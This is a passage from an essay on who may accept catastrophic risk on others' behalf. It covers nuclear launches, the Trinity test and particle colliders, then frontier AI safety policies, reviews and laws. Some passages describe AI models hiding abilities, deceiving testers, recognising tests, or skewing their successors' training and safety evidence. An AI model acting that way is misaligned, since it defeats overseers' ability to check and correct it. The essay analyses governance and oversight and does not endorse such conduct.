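The tiers also depend on the dose to a single person. The safety report must estimate how many people could receive a dose above 5 rem, but that number does not move a launch into a higher tier. A launch with a 1 in a million chance of exposing a city to 30 rem needs the same signature as one with the same chance of exposing a single farmer to that dose.

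### An official in place of consent

All of these rules except the FAA's require more senior people to approve more dangerous decisions. The FAA's rules set a fixed limit instead. A senior official can pay for another safeguard or delay a mission, and may have less at stake in the launch date than the project's manager. The rules differ in who speaks for the people in danger.

| People at risk | Who speaks for them | What a refusal does |
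|---|---|---|
| Military users | A representative of equal rank from the users' side | Stops acceptance, though a commander may still accept the risk |
| NASA employees | Themselves | Lets them avoid the work |
| Astronauts and pilots | A spokesperson and their supervisors | Withholds a consent that NASA requires |
| Rocket passengers | Themselves | Keeps them off the flight |
| The public near a NASA activity | NASA's Administrator or a delegate | Stops the activity, but the refusal would come from NASA itself |
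| The public near a commercial launch | Nobody, though the FAA sets limits | No individual right to refuse |

The military's approach is better in one respect, because its representative comes from the group that would suffer the accident. The official who signs for the public usually works for the agency that wants to go ahead. An official outside that agency, with the military representative's power to withhold concurrence, would at least remove that conflict of interest.

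The President arguably represents the public, since the voters include the launch site's neighbours, but this defence of the present rules is weaker when the risk extends beyond the United States. In January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. No Canadian official had agreed to the launch. American safety analyses under NSPM-20 must cover accidental reentry from orbit, but the memorandum gives foreign governments no part in the authorization.

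### The Trinity test

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calls the first nuclear test a striking predecessor of present decisions to risk everything on the planet. In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a group of physicists in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller asked whether the bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to start others, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that it could not, because the hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusion supplied it.

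Oppenheimer went to Arthur Compton, who led the bomb research in Chicago, with the question of whether the bomb could explode the air or the sea. In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, Compton recalled their agreement that the bomb must never be built unless the physicists firmly concluded that it could not. He wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

After interviewing Compton, the novelist Pearl Buck reported a more precise rule in 1959. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe disputed this in 1976, saying that ignition was impossible and there was no probability to calculate. Compton's memoir doesn't include the number, so Buck may have misunderstood him. If Compton did set this limit, one physicist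 decided how much risk was acceptable for all of humanity. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a three-in-a-million chance would have meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the physics in a secret Los Alamos report. They made pessimistic assumptions where nobody had measured how readily the nuclei react, and still found that energy losses would exceed gains at any temperature. Yet in their last sentence, which Häggström quotes, they called "further work on the subject highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations.

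Häggström treats the report as something the project's leaders had before the test in July 1945, but the surviving report is dated August 1946, thirteen months later. Its last sentence therefore can't show what the leaders had read before the test, though it does show that three experts on the question still saw unresolved issues after the bomb had gone off safely.

Physicists now know that the test could not have ignited the atmosphere. As with Steigleder's empty pistol, that doesn't settle whether the 1945 decision was right, because the leaders had to consider the chance that their calculation was wrong. Nine years later, weapon designers did make a serious mistake about fusion. They expected the Castle Bravo test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, largely because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a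 Japanese fishing boat.

Others besides the physicists in Berkeley knew about the question of whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Robert Serber recalled that the question got into a document sent to Washington, and that officials kept asking about it. On the night of the test, Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether this would happen and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. This annoyed General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. James Conant, a senior science administrator, wrote that when the flash lasted longer than he expected, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

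The published accounts do not show that either Roosevelt or Truman made a decision about this risk. Truman did not learn the details of the project until he became president in April 1945. Few members of Congress knew about the bomb, and the ranchers near the test site received no warning. The Army told the local press that an ammunition store had exploded.

Secrecy explains why nobody held a public debate, since announcing the problem would have revealed the bomb. It is a weaker excuse for leaving out the President, or for not swearing outside physicists to secrecy and asking them to check the calculation. The argument from the Nazi threat was also weaker by then, because Germany had surrendered two months before the test. The existing process was good by the standards of a physics department. Capable people took the worry seriously, did the calculations, and returned to the question several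 times, but those who judged the risk small enough were also building the bomb.

### Particle colliders

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State smashes gold nuclei together to study matter at extreme temperatures. In 1999, shortly before it started up, letters to a magazine and an alarming newspaper story raised the question of whether it could destroy the Earth. Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked the physicists Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek to investigate.

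They considered whether the collisions might create a black hole or cause empty space to collapse into a lower-energy state. They gave most attention to strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter made partly of strange quarks. If a certain kind of strangelet existed and were stable, it might convert the ordinary matter around it, and eventually the whole planet, into strange matter.

Part of the case for safety was that cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years with energies as high as the collider's without destroying it. Three other physicists, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, pointed to collisions in deep space. Dangerous strangelets made there would sometimes drift into stars and destroy them, so the number of exploding stars that astronomers observe limits how often this can happen. From that limit, they calculated that the chance of RHIC causing a catastrophe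 was at most 2 in 100 million.

That figure is far below the 1 in a million a year that HSE calls broadly acceptable for an individual. The physicist Adrian Kent replied in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) that it was not obviously low enough when everyone would die together. With six billion people alive, a chance of 2 in 100 million allows up to 120 expected deaths, and few governments would approve a physics experiment that they expected to kill that many people. The most cautious bound in the Brookhaven report allowed 60,000 expected deaths.

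Kent then asked what bound would match existing policy on radiation. He found that the risk of catastrophe should be no higher than about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year, even giving no weight to future generations. Giving them weight would make the limit stricter. Dar and colleagues' bound was more than a million times Kent's figure, even when spread over ten years of operation.

The physicists could partly answer Kent's objection. The astronomical bounds were upper limits on the risk, and theory gave strong additional reasons to think the true risk was far smaller. The Brookhaven panel put more weight on these reasons in a later version of its report. Kent's objection is strongest against anyone who offered the astronomical bounds alone as sufficient reassurance.

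His standard raises a difficulty of its own, because almost nobody could prove that an unfamiliar experiment meets it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed why in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The chance of a catastrophe includes the chance that the safety argument is wrong:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

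Suppose an argument would rule out a catastrophe completely if it were sound, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake. If the chance of catastrophe given such a mistake is 1 in a million, the total chance is 1 in a billion, which is a million times Kent's limit. The experiment might still be safe. A second, independent argument reduces the total chance much more than making the first argument's calculations more precise.

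Someone has to set a limit on acceptable risk, and Kent's most useful criticism was about who sets it. The laboratory that wanted to run RHIC chose the panel, and one panel member, Busza, led an experiment there. Nobody had set an acceptable risk before the physicists calculated their bounds, so they could treat whatever they found as small enough. Kent proposed agreeing on the limit in advance, doing the research well before the experiment, and including experts with no stake in the experiment in the debate.

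CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, published a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2003 and an updated one in 2008, before the machine started. The second study argued that cosmic rays hitting Earth had already produced collisions equivalent to at least 100,000 LHC programmes. Critics objected that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the planet, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano replied that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes, and have survived for a very long time.

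Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 study worked at CERN. A committee of outside scientists reviewed and endorsed the study, and CERN answers to a council of its member governments, which could have delayed the machine. This was much closer to public authorization than anything at Trinity. Still, the study set no limit on acceptable risk, because it concluded that there was no danger to weigh. Most people in the world also lived in countries with no seat on the council.

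### The lawsuits

In 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, who had sued unsuccessfully over RHIC, asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt American participation in the LHC until the government had completed an environmental review. The judge dismissed the case that September, after the first protons had circulated. She held that the American contribution, less than a tenth of the cost, was too small to require a review. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 for different reasons. It found Wagner's fear too speculative to give him standing, and added that the United States did not control CERN.

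The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request to stop the LHC in August 2008. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected another complaint in 2010. It held that the complainant had to explain coherently how the damage would happen, however large the feared disaster, and had not done so.

Each ruling is reasonable on its own, since the physics in these complaints was weak and anyone could stop any experiment if a frightening story were enough. But someone with a better argument would have met many of the same obstacles. The legal scholar Eric Johnson suggested in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that judges who can't assess the physics could look at the people and institutions behind the safety claims, including their conflicts of interest. A court could then have asked Kent's question about who chose the acceptable risk without settling whether strangelets exist.

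| Decision | What process existed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity, 1945 | Secret calculations by the project's physicists | Outside review, a documented limit and a recorded decision by an elected leader |
| RHIC, 2000 | A published report by a panel the laboratory chose | A limit agreed in advance and assessors with no stake |
| LHC, 2008 | Published studies, outside scientific review and a council of governments | A stated limit and a voice for people outside the member states |

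Because the colliders' safety reports were published, outsiders such as Kent could find weaknesses in them and press for better arguments. Secrecy had prevented this at Trinity. Publication lets outsiders try to persuade the people in charge, but they can't withhold agreement until the risk is reduced, as a users' representative can in the US military.

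## Who accepts the catastrophic risk of frontier AI today?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, gives two officers the final decision on whether the catastrophic risk from the company's Claude models is low enough to carry on. They are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who puts the policy into practice. The company uses "catastrophic" for the most severe dangers, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems.

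### How Anthropic accepts a risk

Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report. It covers the company's publicly available models and any internal models it thinks pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones. Staff experts write a draft, colleagues look for gaps in it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and comments then go to the two officers, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and how development and release may proceed. Afterwards they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect some of its directors.

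The report must estimate the residual risk from each danger and explain whether the benefits justify it. The policy sets no maximum probability of catastrophe and has no equivalent of HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. The officers therefore judge both how large the risk is and how large a risk is worth taking. Anthropic's February 2026 report has a chapter on the benefits of the company's frontier work, such as making safety practices practical and informing the world about AI. These may be real benefits to the public, but Anthropic is estimating their value to everyone else while also selling the models.

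A report needs approval from the board and the Trust only when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the risk one developer adds to what others would create anyway. A company might argue that its dangerous model adds little risk if competitors are about to release equally dangerous ones. Whether or not that argument is sound, a company could use it to excuse a very large risk, so it makes sense to require the extra approvals.

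However, the extra approval depends on the type of argument used, whereas the US military requires a more senior signature when the risk is greater. If Anthropic's staff put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, and the officers concluded, without mentioning competitors, that the benefits justified it, the policy would not require the board's approval. If they did mention competitors, someone would have to decide whether the comparison played a "major" role. The policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of the two people whose power the exception is supposed to limit.

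A board can also replace a chief executive it no longer trusts. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's page about the policy, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. The Trust had not yet demanded such a review when The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covered the August report.

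Anthropic's employees can object to the risk but can't refuse it. The company must give the full report to at least 200 of them, and any employee can anonymously report a breach of the policy. Anthropic also promises that its contracts won't stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Until July, everyone with regular clearance received the full report. Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the evidence is highly sensitive and the company is growing. With 200 informed readers, it would still be hard for the company to publish a misleading version of the report unnoticed.

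### Who draws the lines

The policy names four abilities that call for stronger safeguards. The first two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one with known types and the other with new ones. The third concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, in places where it could do lasting damage. The fourth is the ability to automate research and development, above all AI research, because that could very quickly bring on the other dangers.

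Anthropic counts research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons plausibly related to automation. Doubling in speed means making two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the effective scale of training grows by a factor of 9. At double speed, it would grow by a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in a year.

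In July Anthropic clarified that a model does not cross this threshold if the overall pace of progress stays constant, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, if the yearly factor would have dropped from 9 to 3 but AI tools kept it at 9, the threshold would not be crossed, even though the tools contributed much of the progress. Anthropic chose this rule because it wants to detect when progress starts to accelerate itself, and a constant pace may stay constant.

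The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons changed in May. According to The Next Web, it used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In the August report, the company acknowledged that its models may significantly help such people, but found that they do not meet the new threshold.

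Both changes are defensible. Anthropic has to define abilities that nobody has seen before, so its first attempts were bound to be imperfect, and the board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. But the company can still change a threshold as its models approach it, whereas a chemical plant's owner can't revise HSE's limits after seeing the plant's latest risk estimate. Moving a threshold can change which safeguards apply. For example, outside review of a heavily redacted report is compulsory only once a model crosses the threshold for automated research.

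### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its most recent full report on August 14. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, and decided to continue development.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight main claims. Two of these are that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone undetected. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the second claim were wrong. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from the belief that the models aren't severely misaligned, rather than from an ability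 to stop them if they are.

It therefore matters how well anyone can check this belief. Anthropic lists several ways it might be mistaken. The models may be better at acting covertly than it thinks, they may recognize tests more often than it thinks, and their abilities or inclinations may change suddenly as they grow. As with the colliders, the safety argument itself may be flawed, but here there is no record like that of the cosmic rays to check it against. The report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment, which can supplement human review but is hardly an independent check on whether Claude is trustworthy.

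One model in the report, known only as Model 2, was stronger at many internal tasks than any model Anthropic had released. Staff were using it heavily for coding, autonomous work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic was also less sure of its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement.

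Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from some dangers, such as misuse by customers, but it doesn't remove the danger of misalignment. In the scenario that most concerns Anthropic for now, models used throughout an AI company influence how it trains their successors or distort the evidence about whether they are safe. The public is exposed to that danger once staff begin to use the model, which may be long before any release. If the company concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, the policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days. By then the public may already be exposed, whereas American defence officials must accept a risk before anyone faces it.

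The report did give outsiders something to examine. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the idea of Risk Reports, but he changed his mind in *Anthropic Risk Report* because Anthropic had revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

### Outside reviewers without a veto

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its review of the misalignment chapter on October 20, 67 days after the report came out. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that their best guess was low risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its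 methods would have detected a higher risk.

This was a fairly light review, in which METR saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR now works at Anthropic under a new agreement that lets the company redact some confidential material but not block a report.

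A second review, with much more access, followed on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low. But it doubted the company's conclusion about how close the danger was, because it found that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

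Readers can't easily check which of them is right. METR could freely publish its main conclusions in the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, since faster competitors might increase the danger, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position. METR at least had the right to disclose the redactions and the fact that its findings depended on the missing material.

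The earlier Risk Report, from February, had a similar reception. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe in which Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the published evidence alone, but agreed because of further evidence that had appeared since the model's release. This included METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

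So part of the best evidence that the model was safe to release came from releasing it. That may be a tolerable way to learn about a product whose worst failure is local and reversible, but when the failure could kill everyone, it is like judging whether the Trinity test was safe to run by the fact that the atmosphere did not ignite.

Unlike the outside physicists who criticized the collider reports, METR's reviewers can see unpublished evidence and question Anthropic's staff. They can embarrass the company by publishing a bad review, but the policy never requires their agreement before a decision is made. The public also did not choose these reviewers, although they may care about its interests.

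### From a promise to pause to a promise to explain

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its first policy, in 2023, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped this unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Anthropic replaced it with promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. If the race is close and one competitor is careless, which is probably the most dangerous of the three situations, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider"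 a pause. It argues that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace.

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticized the change in a public exchange with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed costly things the company had done for safety, including strong filters against biological misuse and a delay to its Mythos model. These examples are evidence that Anthropic sometimes holds back voluntarily.

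The company also made its own decision to pause general release in November 2026. Under the policy, the same two officers decide on deployment, so they also decide how long such a pause lasts. On a domination account, people whose safety depends on these choices remain in the company's power even when it chooses well.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) also leaves the decision inside the company. A Safety Advisory Group of employees examines the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. A board committee oversees the process. The framework explicitly allows the board to reverse a decision, whatever the argument for going ahead, but doesn't require the board's approval before release.

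OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards before release when a model reaches "High" capability, and during development as well when it reaches "Critical" capability. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another company releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly and keep its own protections stronger than that company's. According to Axios, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. Like Anthropic with Model 2, OpenAI identified the reason for caution itself and acted on it without outside pressure.

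The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. When a model reaches one, staff must prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. It can refuse, but its members work for the company that is seeking to release the model.

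### A score for the paperwork

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice from every other framework would have scored only 52 percent.

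The companies were weakest at setting a risk tolerance, the area that bears most directly on accepting risk for others. A risk tolerance is the most risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. No company had a documented process for setting one, and almost all scored zero for seeking the views of outsiders or the public on what it should be. Kent had made much the same complaint about the Brookhaven collider.

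The study graded documents, not practice, so a low score does not prove that a company is careless. Engineers may take precautions that nobody wrote down, and a company may ignore a document that scores well. The criteria also come from industries with long records of accidents, whereas an AI company that published a numerical risk tolerance would have no good way to show that it was meeting it. Still, publishing a number would let the public object to the amount of risk the company was prepared to accept.

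The scores are also a year old. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy to require regular Risk Reports, a published judgement about whether the benefits justify the risks, and more outside review. These changes give experts a larger role, but they do not add a numerical risk tolerance or a step where the company asks the public how much risk is acceptable.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study, in which 272 specialists answered questions over several rounds and could reconsider their answers in light of the group's. They judged AI users and the wider public most vulnerable, and nobody asks either group whether it accepts the risk. Users can at least stop buying a product, but someone who has never used AI has no comparable way to withdraw from a danger that Model 2 might create inside Anthropic's offices.

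### What the law adds

Governments have started to turn the companies' frameworks into legal duties. GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Because the laws build on these frameworks, they mostly hold each developer to standards it wrote itself.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Who outside the company can refuse |
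|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Set criteria for acceptable risk and proceed only if the model meets them | The European Commission, which can restrict or withdraw a model on the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Nobody in advance, though the attorney general can seek fines for violations |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Nobody in advance, though the state can seek fines for violations |
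| US federal practice since June 2026 | Offer the government early access to top models, voluntarily | The Commerce Department, which has used export controls to force a withdrawal |

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The EU uses the term "systemic risks" for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models, and Commitment 4 of the Code requires a developer to define in advance which of these risks it will accept. The developer must describe levels of risk in measurable terms, usually by what a model can do, and allow a safety margin. If a model doesn't meet the developer's criteria, the developer must not proceed until it has reduced the risk.

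This requires a company to commit itself before it sees the results, which is what Kent wanted from the physicists. It does not satisfy his other demand, because the people with a stake in the project still choose the limit.

The European Commission provides a check that a voluntary framework lacks. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers and require them to restrict a model or take it off the market, though it doesn't license models before release. The Commission answers to an elected parliament, which can dismiss it. Its powers let it refuse a risk on behalf of people in the EU, but only after officials have found out about the danger. Withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop its developer from using it internally in California.

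California's law, in force since January 2026, covers internal use more directly. The largest developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, and send summaries of their assessments of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise safety concerns. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

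California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident. HSE's societal limit uses nearly the same number of deaths, but it also caps how likely such an accident may be. SB 53 instead refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk and lets the developer decide how much of it is acceptable.

The legal duty may also apply to a weaker document than the one the company advertises. Anthropic addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin objects that this compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, a decision about a model like Model 2 would fall mainly under voluntary promises that Anthropic can amend.

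The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have decided whether the remaining risk was too great, whatever the developer's own framework allowed. The governor later negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

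### When Washington refused

The US government has exercised more power in practice than its written rules suggest. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI later limited the initial release of another model at the government's request.

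For 19 days, then, officials outside the company refused to accept the risk, and their refusal held. They answer to an elected president, so they have a better claim to speak for Americans than Anthropic's officers or METR. They could also act within days, while a legislature might have taken years.

Residents near a British chemical plant can read how HSE chose its limits, but the American public has no equivalent account for frontier AI. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Outsiders can't tell what level of risk would lead officials to block a model, or whether they would treat two companies alike. Export controls also exist mainly to keep technology out of the wrong hands abroad, and a model that poses no such problem could still be dangerous because its own goals are misaligned.

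The early access is also tied to release, so the voluntary framework gives the government no obvious occasion to object to a model that a company keeps internal. And if officials do refuse, they act for only one country. A catastrophe would also affect people elsewhere, but their governments had no formal part in the decisions to withdraw Anthropic's models and to let them return.

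## Can AI developers justify accepting this risk for everyone else?

Frontier developers can defend their decisions by arguing that others would build the technology anyway, that its benefits outweigh its dangers, that people accept the risk by using AI, or that nobody has shown the danger to be real. Olle Häggström, the Swedish mathematician who compared AI development with the Trinity test, concludes that the leading companies' conduct is morally impermissible.

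### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A canal bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. A sensible passenger would refuse, because the jump would save five minutes but have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. Nobody knew how likely the model was to cause a catastrophe, eight billion lives were at stake instead of four, and Altman, unlike the driver, had not asked the people he might endanger. Häggström thinks each of these differences gives Altman more reason for restraint, though he grants that a powerful AI model could do far more good than a slightly shorter taxi ride.

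Häggström would not object to a model with a 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of ending civilization. But at one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8 billion divided by 1 million, or 8,000, which he considers a great many for a single product. He does not call this figure decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms can lead to absurd conclusions. Counting the 10<sup>16</sup> people who might live in the future would raise the figure to 10 billion, but he considers that a distraction when people alive today are in danger.

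His case therefore doesn't depend on an exact limit. He puts the current risk in double-digit percentages, far above anything he would accept. He says developers should have to show convincingly that a model's risk is small before they deploy it, and he doubts their tests can show this. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a model that can deceive its testers may hide what it can do. Testing also exposes the testers to the model.

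A critic would attack the double-digit estimate first, because METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's existing models was probably low. Häggström could accept that assessment and still object to where the companies are heading, so his argument is stronger against the whole course of development than against any single release.

Häggström largely agrees with Hansson that individual informed consent is poorly suited to projects like this. But he thinks the companies still owe the public a collective decision, partly because even a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would transform jobs and the rest of society.

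### The Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023 that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of human extinction they would accept in return for continued AI development. He put his own at 2 percent. With eight billion people alive, a risk of that size amounts to 160 million expected deaths.

Aaronson's reason is that AI might save humanity from other threats. Suppose those threats have a 6 percent chance of ending humanity this century, and AI would halve it. Accepting a 2 percent risk from AI would then lower the total to about 5 percent. If the other threats amounted to only 3 percent, the same choice would raise the total to about 3.5 percent. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) similarly concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with everything else,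 and to increase it otherwise.

Aaronson's 2 percent covers AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying it to each new model, because if 2 percent is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new version of Claude and Gemini. The chance of surviving *n* such releases is 0.98 to the power of *n*.

| Releases at 2 percent each | Chance of a catastrophe by then |
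|---|---|
| 1 | 2 percent |
| 10 | 18 percent |
| 35 | 51 percent |
| 100 | 87 percent |

If each release carries an independent 2 percent risk of catastrophe, a catastrophe is more likely than not after 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2 percent, the risk from each release would have to be about 1 in 1,700. Someone would also have to divide that 2 percent among competing companies, much as a town with fifty slightly dangerous factories would need an authority to decide which ones could stay.

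The table assumes that the risks are independent and equal, but probably neither is quite true. Suppose the only risk is that a training method all the companies share has a fatal flaw, which would appear in the first model to use it. The total risk across all 35 releases would then be 2 percent. The risks are also unlikely to be equal, since a more capable model can do more damage, so past releases that went well are only limited evidence about the next one.

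### "Others would build it anyway"

Developers often argue in their defense that their marginal risk is small. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further and argues that his company's is negative. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models, and that with the right choices it can become very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

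Amodei says a careful company can also change how its rivals behave. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and reports that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in these practices. He calls this a "race to the top". If he is right, the world is safer with Anthropic in it, and a conscientious company that withdrew would only leave AI development to less careful ones.

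However, every developer can make this argument. Suppose there are five developers, and the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent as long as at least one of them continues. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would change nothing, so each has a marginal risk of zero. Yet if all five stopped, the risk would disappear. A rule that lets each developer proceed because its own marginal risk is small would therefore allow the full 20 percent risk.

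According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders shared that ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and then xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group had a reason to think it would be the careful one, and the result was four competing companies. Häggström accepts that "someone else will do it" helps explain why companies race, but denies that it excuses them.

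A company can be more careful than its rivals and still increase the total risk. Suppose Anthropic's example persuades its rivals to adopt safeguards that lower the risk by 2 percentage points, but competition from Anthropic leaves everyone less time for safety work and raises it by 3. Anthropic would then have increased the risk by 1 point overall, despite its good practices. Amodei concedes that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field. He says the company's record supports the strategy overall, though nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

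The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar dilemma in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, can take a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. George might reasonably take the job to slow the work down, but he would lose that excuse if he worked faster than the other chemist would have.

Anyone who justifies the risk by pointing to competitors also has a reason to support rules that bind everybody, because such rules would restrain those competitors. Anthropic has gone some way towards supporting them. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported in June that the company thought a slowdown might help if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. By September both Amodei and Altman were saying that development needed to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement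 on safety* (2026). That makes it hard for either to keep citing the other as the reason he can't slow down. They do have a practical excuse, since Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

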